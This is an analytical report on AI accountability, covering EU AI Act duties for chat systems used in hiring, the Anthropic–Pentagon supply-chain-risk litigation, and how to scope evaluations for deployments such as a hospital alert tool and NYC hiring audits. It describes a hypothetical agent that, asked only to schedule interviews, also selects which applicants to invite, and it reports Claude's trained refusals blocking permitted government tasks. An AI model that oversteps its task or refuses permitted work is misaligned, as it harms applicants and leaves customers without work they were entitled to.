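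Builders have a fair complaint, because nobody can test a chat system properly for every listed use, from border control to exam marking, and a builder cannot see most of what its customers do. But a company that sells to HR departments shouldn't be able to avoid responsibility for HR uses by adding a clause that excludes them. Paragraph 12 is a reasonable compromise, though it requires only that the builder's documents be consistent with each other. A builder could exclude hiring in all its documents and still sell to thousands of companies whose recruiters use the product daily.

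The guidelines remain a draft. The European Commission took comments on them until 23 July 2026, and Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described them as a draft on 12 November. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year, but this is a vendor's blog post and weak evidence for a date. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

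### Three ways to put a chat system into hiring

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) examines what happens when a general-purpose chat system is used for a high-risk task. Its author, Daniel Schnurr, is a professor at Regensburg, and CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series or contributed to it, which matters where the paper argues for lighter duties on business.

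A company licenses the chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the underlying model a job description, a batch of CVs and a prepared prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons for each candidate. Under Article 25(1)(c), the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the system's purpose, even though it has not altered the model.

The draft guidelines support this. Their high-risk examples include a tool that scores and ranks job candidates. Recruiters can overrule the tool, but it is still high-risk because its ranking is a primary input to their decision. This is the easy case because the company deliberately built a recruiting tool.

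In the office assistant case, the company licenses the same system as a general assistant for all its staff. HR employees still screen and rank applicants themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs and transcripts. Some also ask it for systematic comparisons of candidates' skills, experience and degrees. Schnurr finds it unclear whether the company has become a provider.

Under the draft guidelines, converting file formats or sorting degrees into standard categories may count as preparation, and software that shows an unaltered employment history may fall outside the hiring rules. Assessing how well a candidate matches the job description is high-risk. A table comparing applicants for one job comes close to such an assessment, particularly if its columns follow the job's requirements. A summary is harder to classify. It gives no score, but it leaves things out, and an applicant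 whose most relevant job is omitted may miss out on an interview without anyone having evaluated her.

Even a clear answer on the task would not settle who changed the purpose. The company bought an office assistant, the HR manager may not know that it has been used to compare CVs, and the employee who first did so was trying to get through a pile of them. Schnurr warns that a low threshold for a change of purpose would turn many ordinary deployers into providers, contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. He gives the similar example of university teachers who use the assistant to write exam questions and sample solutions, then mark the students' answers by hand.

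He has a point about the teachers, but his argument is weaker for the comparisons of job applicants. Applicants face much the same risk from the assistant as from the purpose-built tool, and they have less protection, because there is no record of which applicants the assistant compared and no test of whether it treats them alike. A high threshold would also reward employers for not checking how staff use the assistant. CERRE recommends that the Commission's guidance cover systems that gradually come to do high-risk work through everyday use by staff, and this is probably the gap that affects the most people.

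In the third case, the builder creates an agent by adding the ability to plan, reason and use outside tools. If the agent is connected to an organisation's information systems, it may carry out steps that contribute to a high-risk purpose, even though nobody deployed it for that.

Suppose a manager asks the agent to arrange ten interviews for a vacancy by Friday. The agent has access to the recruitment inbox, finds 400 applications, picks ten and sends the invitations. The manager asked only for scheduling, but the agent also chose whom to interview, and no person read the other 390 applications.

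Article 25(1)(c) applies only when someone modifies the intended purpose, and CERRE concludes that it does not suit systems whose real purpose emerges from their own behaviour. The draft guidelines cover agents only partly. They treat linked actions as one system when the actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose, so a builder cannot escape the rules by splitting a hiring tool into harmless-looking pieces. This does not cover the manager's agent, which was not deliberately designed for such a purpose.

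### Setting the context and owning the risk

These cases suggest that whoever sets the context owns the risk in it. This rule looks better than making whoever signed the approval own the risk, because it assigns the risk to the party whose choice created the danger. It assumes that one party set the context, could see the risk, and could have chosen otherwise. It also assumes that someone who knowingly makes such a choice should answer for what follows.

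The company with the recruiting tool set its context almost alone. Hospital B chose its wards, but the builder wrote instructions covering adults in hospital, and the regulator accepted them. With the office assistant, the employer chose the users and their access, and the HR staff supplied the purpose. The rule therefore works better when applied to each part of a context than to the whole. Hospital B owns the risk from its choice of wards and staffing, and the builder owns the risk from the breadth of the use it declared.

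Hospital B knows how rarely its ward patients deteriorate, and the builder knows that most of its test records came from intensive care. Neither fact looks alarming alone, but someone who knew both could predict the false alarms. A deployer can fairly own the risk in its wards only if the builder has told it what the tests covered. Builders also get little information from deployers. CERRE finds that the Act appears to place no direct duty on a customer to tell the original builder about a modification, and that a builder with many customers may find it impossible to monitor what they all do.

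Deployers have the most power to choose otherwise. Hospital B could have started with one ward, or kept the tool out of the wards until it had been tested locally. It could not have retrained the model, so it can own the decision to use a flawed tool but not the flaw. Users have much less choice. The HR employee with two days to read 300 CVs did, strictly speaking, set the purpose, but making her the owner for that reason would put her in the same position as the nurse who is blamed for a bad alarm threshold.

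The last assumption, about knowledge, is hard to apply to the agent because nobody knew that it would select applicants. But the employer did know that it had given the agent access to applicants' files and permission to send email. If it kept no log of what the agent did, or never read the log, its ignorance is a poor excuse. An employer that bought a writing assistant and received these abilities in an update has a better excuse. In that case the builder changed the permissions, which are part of the deployment context, and should own at least the risk of having switched on the new abilities without asking.

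## When supplier and customer disagree about permitted uses

The European Commission wants builders to state clearly which uses they exclude. A customer may want one of those uses anyway and be powerful enough to insist on it. This happened in 2026 between Anthropic, which builds the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Two federal courts have ruled on the dispute and reached different conclusions.

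### What a use restriction is

A use restriction is a limit that a supplier sets on what its customer may do with a system. The supplier may write the limit into the contract or a usage policy that customers accept, or train or program the system to refuse certain tasks.

A safety specification sets how well a system must perform, such as a maximum error rate, and under what conditions. An evaluator can test whether the system meets it. A regulator's condition has the force of law, like California's cap of 30 cars on Cruise's first paid service. A use restriction in a contract binds the customer only because the customer agreed to it.

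The same requirement can fall into any of these categories. "A person must review every output" is a safety specification if tests showed that the system is accurate enough only with a reviewer, a regulator's condition if FDA writes it into a clearance, and a use restriction if the supplier insists on it for its own reasons. Problems arise when a supplier defends a use restriction as a safety measure but offers no test results that the customer can check.

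The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three layers of protection for the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes block it, and has customers accept a usage policy. Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Claude Gov's monitor can record risk scores but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

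Anthropic's policy for the department allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, found that these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used the model.

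### From contract talks to the courts

The limits caused no trouble for some time. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, one of the department's platforms. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

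On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. The same month, American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), media reports that Anthropic put into the court record identify this as the operation that Anthropic and the department fell out over. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the department's negotiations, said in a court declaration that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the department that the company had no objection, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use.

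Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that bars a company from sensitive government systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Judge Lin later noted that Hegseth would be treating Anthropic as a danger in the first case and as essential to national security in the second.

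Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. He formalized the designation on 3 March under two statutes. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

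Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, remarking that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it had real security concerns, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that was hearing the challenge under the second statute, refused on 8 April to suspend that designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed one company's financial losses against having courts manage how the department obtains AI during a war.

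On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled against it by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined him and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. (A Bloomberg Law report, quoted in PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), mistakenly credits Henderson with the majority opinion.)

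On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, which is a small sample for a forecast.

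The designation that Judge Lin struck down has no effect for now, but the other still lets the department exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk because its terms forbid uses such as weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But RedState lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic had allowed. The accounts agree on the two prohibitions, so the arguments below concern only those.

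### Why the two courts could differ

The two statutes define a supply-chain risk differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a covered product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
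| Court that applied it | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Openly insisting on contract terms is not a supply-chain risk | Training a model to refuse tasks can be one, whatever the motive |

Judge Lin read section 3252 as covering hidden sabotage and hacking. She also found that the department had skipped steps the law requires. There was no evidence that it had considered less drastic measures, and Michael wrote the risk assessment while negotiating with Anthropic, although the department's rules assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence.

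The D.C. Circuit majority decided that the word "manipulate" in section 4713 does not require a bad motive. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training restrictions into it, and that the statute applies to what a supplier does, regardless of why. Katsas accepted that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions". In her dissent, Henderson argued that Congress meant to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her objection that, on the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being designated a supply chain risk.

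The wording of the statutes explains only part of the disagreement. Both courts also considered whether the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Judge Lin concluded that it had, while the D.C. Circuit concluded from much the same events that the department acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term. The courts differed partly because Judge Lin was also reviewing the President's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic, and the government conceded that the ban had no basis in statute.

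The two courts also emphasised different technical facts. Judge Lin found that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it. The D.C. Circuit noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Both can be true, because a company that cannot change an installed model still decides how the next one will behave. The refusals described in press accounts involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence, not the two prohibited uses. They show that training can interfere with permitted work, which is a problem for the department but separate from the contract dispute.

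### The supplier's case

Anthropic's position depends on four claims:

1. The supplier knows where its model is unreliable.
2. The model is too unreliable for the excluded uses.
3. The supplier keeps some responsibility for harm that it could foresee when it supplied the model.
4. A supplier with that responsibility may refuse to supply the model for those uses.

Amodei told the department that the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail. A developer sees its model fail in many settings, while each customer sees only the failures in its own. But Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts and neither runs nor supervises its tests, so it doesn't know how often Claude would fail with the department's data and safeguards. Anthropic's general knowledge is enough to justify a warning, but whether it justifies a ban depends on how serious the failures are.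 The order includes Anthropic's beliefs about that but no error rates. Judge Lin didn't need them, because she was deciding whether the government's measures were lawful, not whether Claude could safely aim a weapon.

Unreliability is also a better argument against autonomous weapons than against surveillance. Anthropic said that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, which is a reliability problem. But it also said that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. That danger grows as the model improves, and the argument about it concerns what the law should forbid. An AI company can contribute to that debate, and may decline to sell because of its concerns, but knowing how its model fails gives it no special authority on what the law should be.

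Anthropic has no practical control over a model after delivery, and the department could use this to answer the claim about responsibility. But Anthropic does have control before delivery, and someone who hands over a tool expecting it to fail in the planned use is partly to blame for the failure. The lack of control afterwards is a good reason to settle the terms at the start.

Nobody in the case seriously disputes that Anthropic may decline to sell, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The harder question is whether a company should sell to the military on conditions, because the two sides may interpret those conditions differently in the middle of an operation. Michael said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call for permission to make an exception to a prohibition. Anthropic later offered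 to state in the contract that it had no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions, according to sworn testimony described in *Anthropic vs DoW 6 the court rules*. That wording partly addresses the department's concern, but both prohibitions would have remained, and someone would still have had to decide whether a particular operation fell under them.

### The customer's case

The department's position also has four parts:

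1. Lawful authority over military operations belongs to public officials.
2. A supplier's use restriction takes away some of that authority.
3. A tool that may refuse a lawful task is itself a risk.
4. The department should therefore buy only AI that it may use for any lawful purpose.

Anthropic accepts that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, as Amodei has said publicly. The D.C. Circuit majority held that balancing the risks is a job for the President and the secretary. This has a good democratic justification, because voters and Congress can hold those officials to account but not a company's executives. However, lawfulness is only a minimum standard. The model may not be accurate enough for a lawful use, and the law on AI surveillance may be out of date.

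Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from, which suggests that a restriction on one product doesn't reduce the department's authority much. The department's better argument is that it cannot replace Claude overnight once contractors have built it into their systems. It also told Judge Lin that ordinary purchasing powers would not deal adequately with Anthropic as a subcontractor. She answered that the existing rules appear to cover subcontractors and that Michael's memo had never raised the problem. Dependence on a system is a strong reason to settle terms before installing it, but a weaker reason to change them afterwards.

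The claim about refusals is stronger than Anthropic's supporters tend to acknowledge. Katsas wrote that the department reasonably worried that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". A refusal at the wrong moment could kill soldiers who rely on the tool. But an installed model does not change by itself, and the department already tests each new version with prompts based on its planned uses. Those tests should catch many refusals, though not all, because a small change in wording can change a language model's response.

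The same uncertainty applies to ordinary mistakes and to every supplier's models. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Removing the prohibition from the contract would not make Claude better at identifying targets, and a weapon that sometimes picks the wrong target is dangerous even if it never refuses.

Buying only AI without use restrictions is a reasonable policy for the department, and Judge Lin agreed that it may choose its suppliers. Whether it may apply the supply chain label to a company that refuses those terms is a separate question. Nearly every supplier of language models trains them to refuse some requests, so the majority's reading of "manipulate" could bring most of the industry within the definition. Anthropic's petition argues that the ruling "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic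 seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). CCIA, an industry association that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The department must still find that a significant risk exists before applying the label, but courts defer heavily to such findings.

### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth's January memo makes all lawful uses the default for the department's AI contracts. It calls for models "free from usage policy constraints", according to *When the court said Orwellian*. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised the same concerns and would never hold a veto over the department.

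The terms of the other contracts may be less simple than that. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon around the time the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsed. OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. An angry memo from a competitor is weak evidence of what OpenAI's contract requires, but it suggests that a company could accept a lawful-use clause and keep some technical safeguards. According to MeriTalk, Michael said that the department was installing OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini on classified networks in place of Claude.

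A lawful-use clause settles who decides which uses are permitted under the contract, but the supplier's training still affects which requests the model refuses and how well it performs the rest. A department that wants a model without supplier limits therefore has to test the model as well as read the contract.

### Who should test for the disputed use

Each way of dividing the decision also divides the testing.

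| Arrangement | Who decides on the disputed use | Who should test, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| The contract excludes the use | Supplier | The supplier tests the use as far as it can and states which results would lift the ban |
| The contract allows any lawful use | Customer | The customer tests each use before starting it, and the supplier discloses known failures |
| The supplier builds in refusals | Supplier, in practice | The supplier tests that the model refuses what it should, and the customer tests that it does not refuse permitted work |
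| The customer changes supplier | Customer | The customer tests the new model for every use, including those the old model already served |

If the supplier excludes a use because the technology is not ready, it should be willing to say what would count as ready. Amodei said some uses were beyond what "today's technology" can do safely, which implies the ban could end. Without a stated threshold, the department cannot tell whether a better model would lead Anthropic to allow the use or whether the objection is really moral. The two would have to design the test for readiness together, because Anthropic lacks the department's classified data and knowledge of its missions.

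Under a lawful-use clause, the department takes over the choice of context, so it should also take over the testing. In an invented example, a model labels 1,000 vehicles in drone video and gets 40 wrong, and a human reviewer catches 36 of the mistakes, so four get through. If the department later lets a weapon act on the labels without a reviewer, all 40 get through, although the model and the contract are the same. A test of the reviewed system would provide little evidence about the unreviewed use, and a contract that permits both uses doesn't show that the department is ready for both.

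The department's authorizing officials do not answer for a model's accuracy, so the department could accept those 40 errors without anyone deciding to. A supplier's ban on autonomous weapons at least prevents that. Once the ban is gone, a named person has to accept the errors before the weapon goes into use.

Replacing a supplier creates more testing work. Michael said in June that the department had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic's models, roughly three months after the designation. Years of good experience with Claude are little help in predicting how often another company's model will mislabel a vehicle or refuse a lawful request.

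## Scoping an evaluation to a deployment context

Anyone testing a system for a particular use, such as a military department changing suppliers or a hospital buying a warning tool, must first decide what the test should cover. An evaluation's scope is the set of claims, conditions and system configurations that its results can support. This scope can be much narrower than the use an approver permits based on those results. For example, Clew's clearance covers step-down units, though its published tests used intensive-care records.

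NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a future international standard, distinguishes verification from validation. Verification checks a system against its specification, so a builder can do it before finding any customers. Validation checks whether the system meets the requirements of an intended use, so the evaluator must know that use, its context and the organisation's needs. A hospital that buys a thoroughly verified tool may therefore be the first to validate it.

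### Eight steps

The steps below set the scope of such a test. The examples concern Hospital B, which plans to run the warning tool on its general wards.

1. State the decision that the results will inform. Hospital B is deciding whether to switch the tool on in one ward, in every ward or not at all. France's evaluation institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with limited time and expertise to settle this first, according to the UK AI Security Institute.
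2. State the claim that the decision depends on. "The tool is accurate" is too vague to test. Hospital B could use "on our general wards, the tool flags at least 75% of the patients who deteriorate, and at least one alert in five is correct". *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a study of how other industries run audits, gives similar advice. Its example is to ask whether an advertising platform violates a particular part of the Fair Housing Act, instead of whether it is biased.
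3. Describe the deployment context, including staffing, inputs and permissions, in enough detail for another hospital to tell whether its wards are similar.
4. List the ways harm could occur. The tool could miss a patient, a false alert could take the only nurse away from someone sicker, nurses could start to ignore alerts, and a doctor could send a patient home because of a low score.
5. Fix the configuration: the model version, the alarm threshold, any tools and instructions the model receives, and the human checks around it. If nurses will have to confirm readings before the tool scores them, they should do so in the test.
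6. Choose a test population that resembles the people the system will affect. For Hospital B that means ward patients in the proportions in which they arrive, including those who come in at night and at weekends.
7. Set the pass mark before anyone sees the results.
8. Record what the evaluation left out, and why. If Hospital B leaves out patients whose notes are still on paper, the results don't cover them.

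The pass mark is the most important thing to set before testing, because someone who has already seen that 7% of alerts were correct can usually find a reason why 7% is enough. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to changes in AI agents by having the deployer declare its decision rule and the harm it will tolerate before running new tests. If a pilot shows that the pass mark was badly chosen, the hospital can change it, but it should write down the reason and test again on new patients.

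Official guidance follows much the same order. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the United States, Britain and the EU, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. It tells evaluators to fix their purpose first, define exactly what they are measuring, acknowledge what they exclude, and test under conditions close to real use. It covers only automatically graded tests, so it doesn't help much with evaluating agents or how staff respond to a model's output.

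In January 2025 the FDA proposed a seven-step framework for assessing the credibility of output from AI models that companies use in drug applications, summarised in *FDA proposes framework to assess AI model output credibility* (2025). The company defines the question and the "context of use", assesses the risk, writes a plan, carries it out, documents the results and any deviations, and judges whether the model is adequate for that context.

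Published test results rarely come with this much information. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 100,000 public results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting was missing, such as the prompt template or the output length limit. Where several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half the cases. A deployer that relies on a score with missing settings cannot tell whether it would be running the same system that was tested.

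### From a worry to a measurement

Listing the ways harm could occur is difficult because the people who know the workplace rarely design the tests. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a way to collect what those people know before anyone chooses a metric.

The team starts with the people who will decide on, use, oversee or be affected by the system; its purpose and foreseeable variants of its use; the workplace's constraints and habits; its documents and logs; and its legal obligations. Through interviews, workshops and reading, the team finds out what matters to those people. It then groups their concerns and defines each as a "construct", meaning an observable property or outcome. Finally, it traces how the system's behaviour could lead to that outcome, which suggests indicators to measure. A language model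 can help sort the documents, but Holmes and colleagues expect incentives, time pressure and informal workarounds to emerge usually only in conversation with staff.

The main output is a Context Brief, which sets out who is involved, the likely uses, the decision points, the possible routes to harm and what remains uncertain. For each question, it also notes whether running the software will provide the evidence or whether getting it requires watching people use the software.

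Their example is a publicly owned rail company with 1,000 employees that recruits controllers for safety-critical posts in 20 regions. It plans to buy a tool that ranks applicants and has a chatbot HR staff can question about them. The table pairs concerns and constructs from the example with indicators. Some indicators come from the evidence needs in the sample brief, and the others are suggestions.

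| Concern | Construct | Possible indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool save staff time or create rework? | Productivity | Staff hours per shortlist, including time spent correcting rankings |
| Do staff rely on it too much and lose skills? | Over-reliance | How often they override a ranking, and whether they read the application before the chatbot's summary |
| Does it shift liability to frontline workers? | Accountability | Whether the company records overrides and who made them |
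| Who benefits, and who takes on new risks? | Fairness and equity | Shortlisting rates by group, and the gap between shortlisted candidates' skills and industry norms |

The brief identifies a risk that testing the ranking model alone would miss. HR staff with too many applications may accept the top-ranked candidates by default, and the selection criteria may neglect the ability to manage disruption, which controllers need. The company could then hire worse controllers even if the tool ranks people as the supplier promised.

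Holmes and colleagues illustrate the method with a hypothetical rail company and leave trials in real organisations to future work. They warn that many organisations lack the skills to run the process, and that internal documents are often incomplete or out of date. Nobody yet knows whether a team that writes a Context Brief finds more problems than a team that spends the same week talking to staff.

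The method also does not set a pass mark, and some indicators are hard to interpret without one. If HR staff override 2% of rankings, the rankings may be excellent or the staff may have stopped checking them. An evaluator could tell the difference by adding some deliberately misranked applications and counting how many the staff catch.

A ward nurse in Hospital B would probably worry that the tool will keep sending her to patients who are fine. The construct to measure is the burden of false alerts, and the obvious indicator is the share of alerts that are correct. That share is lower on a general ward than in intensive care because a smaller proportion of ward patients deteriorate.

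### The same accuracy in two hospitals

Suppose the company reports a sensitivity of 80%, meaning the tool flags 80% of patients who deteriorate, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it leaves 90% of the other patients unflagged. Suppose both figures hold in each hospital, but 10% of patients deteriorate in Hospital A's intensive-care unit and 1% on Hospital B's wards.

| Per 10,000 patients | Hospital A | Hospital B |
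|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct alerts | 800 | 80 |
| Missed patients | 200 | 20 |
| False alerts | 900 | 990 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 47% | 7.5% |

The general formula, with prevalence meaning the proportion of patients who deteriorate, is:

share of correct alerts = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

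The company's figures are true in both hospitals, but Hospital B's claim that at least one alert in five is correct is false. To meet that claim with 80 correct alerts, the tool can raise at most 320 false ones. That is 3.2% of the 9,900 patients who do not deteriorate, so the tool would need a specificity of about 96.8%. To match Hospital A, where 47% of alerts are correct, it would need about 99.1%. Raising the alarm threshold might increase specificity enough, but the tool would then miss more deteriorating patients, which is why Hospital B's claim also sets a minimum sensitivity.

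The one-in-five threshold is a judgement, and another hospital could reasonably choose a different one. If 7.5% of alerts are correct, nurses make about 13 checks for each patient they catch. At two minutes a check, that is under half an hour to find a patient who may be dying, which seems worthwhile as long as the nurses keep checking. Testing the system on old records can show how many alerts would be false, but a pilot on the ward is needed to learn whether nurses keep answering them. The builder cannot set the threshold alone because it doesn't know how long a check takes on these wards or what the nurses would otherwise be doing.

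### How many trials are enough

The test population also has to include enough patients who deteriorate. If Hospital B replays the records of 1,000 recent ward patients, about ten of them will have deteriorated. If the tool flags eight of them, its measured sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%, so the hospital cannot tell whether the tool meets the 75% minimum. If the tool flagged 160 of 200 patients who deteriorated, the interval would narrow to about 74% to 85%, which still doesn't quite rule out a sensitivity below 75%. Finding 200 such patients would take about 20,000 ward records.

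Detecting rare but serious failures takes much larger tests. Suppose the software occasionally calculates an alert but fails to deliver it. If this happens at a rate of *p* per trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/*n*. So 300 trials without a failure can rule out only rates above 1%, and ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

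If one trial fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, so the evaluator would need some 47,000 trials to show a rate below 1 in 10,000. Fixing the fault means the earlier trials no longer count in full, because the repaired software is a new configuration. The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Replaying 300 patients' records a hundred times each gives 30,000 runs but far fewer than 30,000 independent trials.

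A system that passes its evaluation could still fail fairly often at scale. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a million uses would cause about 100 failures. A hospital that uses the tool 10,000 times a year would see about one failure a year and might attribute it to chance. Only the builder, or an approver that collects reports from many hospitals, could see all 100. An approver that permits a system nationally therefore has good reason to set a stricter threshold than any single hospital would.

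NIST acknowledges practical limits on how many tests anyone can run, and a human check can reduce the number needed. If a pharmacist catches 90% of the dosing errors made by a tool that errs once in 1,000 cases, one error in 10,000 cases would get through, and 3,000 error-free trials of the tool, instead of 30,000, would support that rate. This works only if the evaluator has also tested the pharmacist's 90% catch rate under a realistic workload. The alternative is to begin with few patients and close monitoring, and to expand as evidence accumulates.

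A hospital with too few records of its own might borrow some from other hospitals. This gives it more data but also brings in data from wards with different patients and staffing. New York City has written rules for this trade-off in a different field.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out what the audit must contain.

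The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, under the four-fifths rule of thumb.

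The city fixed the measure, the groups and the timetable. It did not set a pass mark, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply with Local Law 144, although other discrimination law would apply. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules also leave the auditor to decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

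The department's rules on data depend on how long an employer has used the tool.

- An employer that has never used it may rely on an audit of other employers' data, or on test data, which means anything other than records of the tool's real use.
- An employer with some records, but too few for a statistically significant audit, may rely on pooled data if it gives its own records to the auditor. It may also use test data, in which case the published summary must explain why and describe where the data came from.
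- An employer with enough records of its own may use them alone or contribute them to a pool, but may not use test data.

It is sensible for an employer to borrow evidence when it has none and add its own as it gains experience. But the rules set no minimum for the employer's share of the pool, and pooling can hide a disparity at one employer. Suppose one employer uses the tool on 200 men and 200 women and advances 100 men and 50 women, for a ratio of 0.5. The other employers in the pool advance half of their 4,800 men and half of their 4,800 women. The pooled rates are then 50% for men and 49% for women, and the published ratio is 0.98.

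Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from the law's start until early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real use, 16% used test data, and the rest did not make clear which they used. Some of the test data was close to meaningless. In one case the auditors made up applicants' scores with a random number generator, and in another every group had the same selection rate.

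The reports also left out most of what a scope should record. Sixty-two percent of the audits did not name the job, and readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. Employers set different score thresholds for advancing a candidate, so pooled results may not match how any one employer uses the tool. Several companies, including JetBlue and Pfizer, appeared to have posted results from the same analyses.

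In 83% of audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that if all the unknown applicants belonged to a single group, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme, and the figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones. Under either assumption, readers cannot rely on the published ratios as they stand. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination, but the team has published its data and code for others to check.

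The New York State Comptroller then examined the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department.

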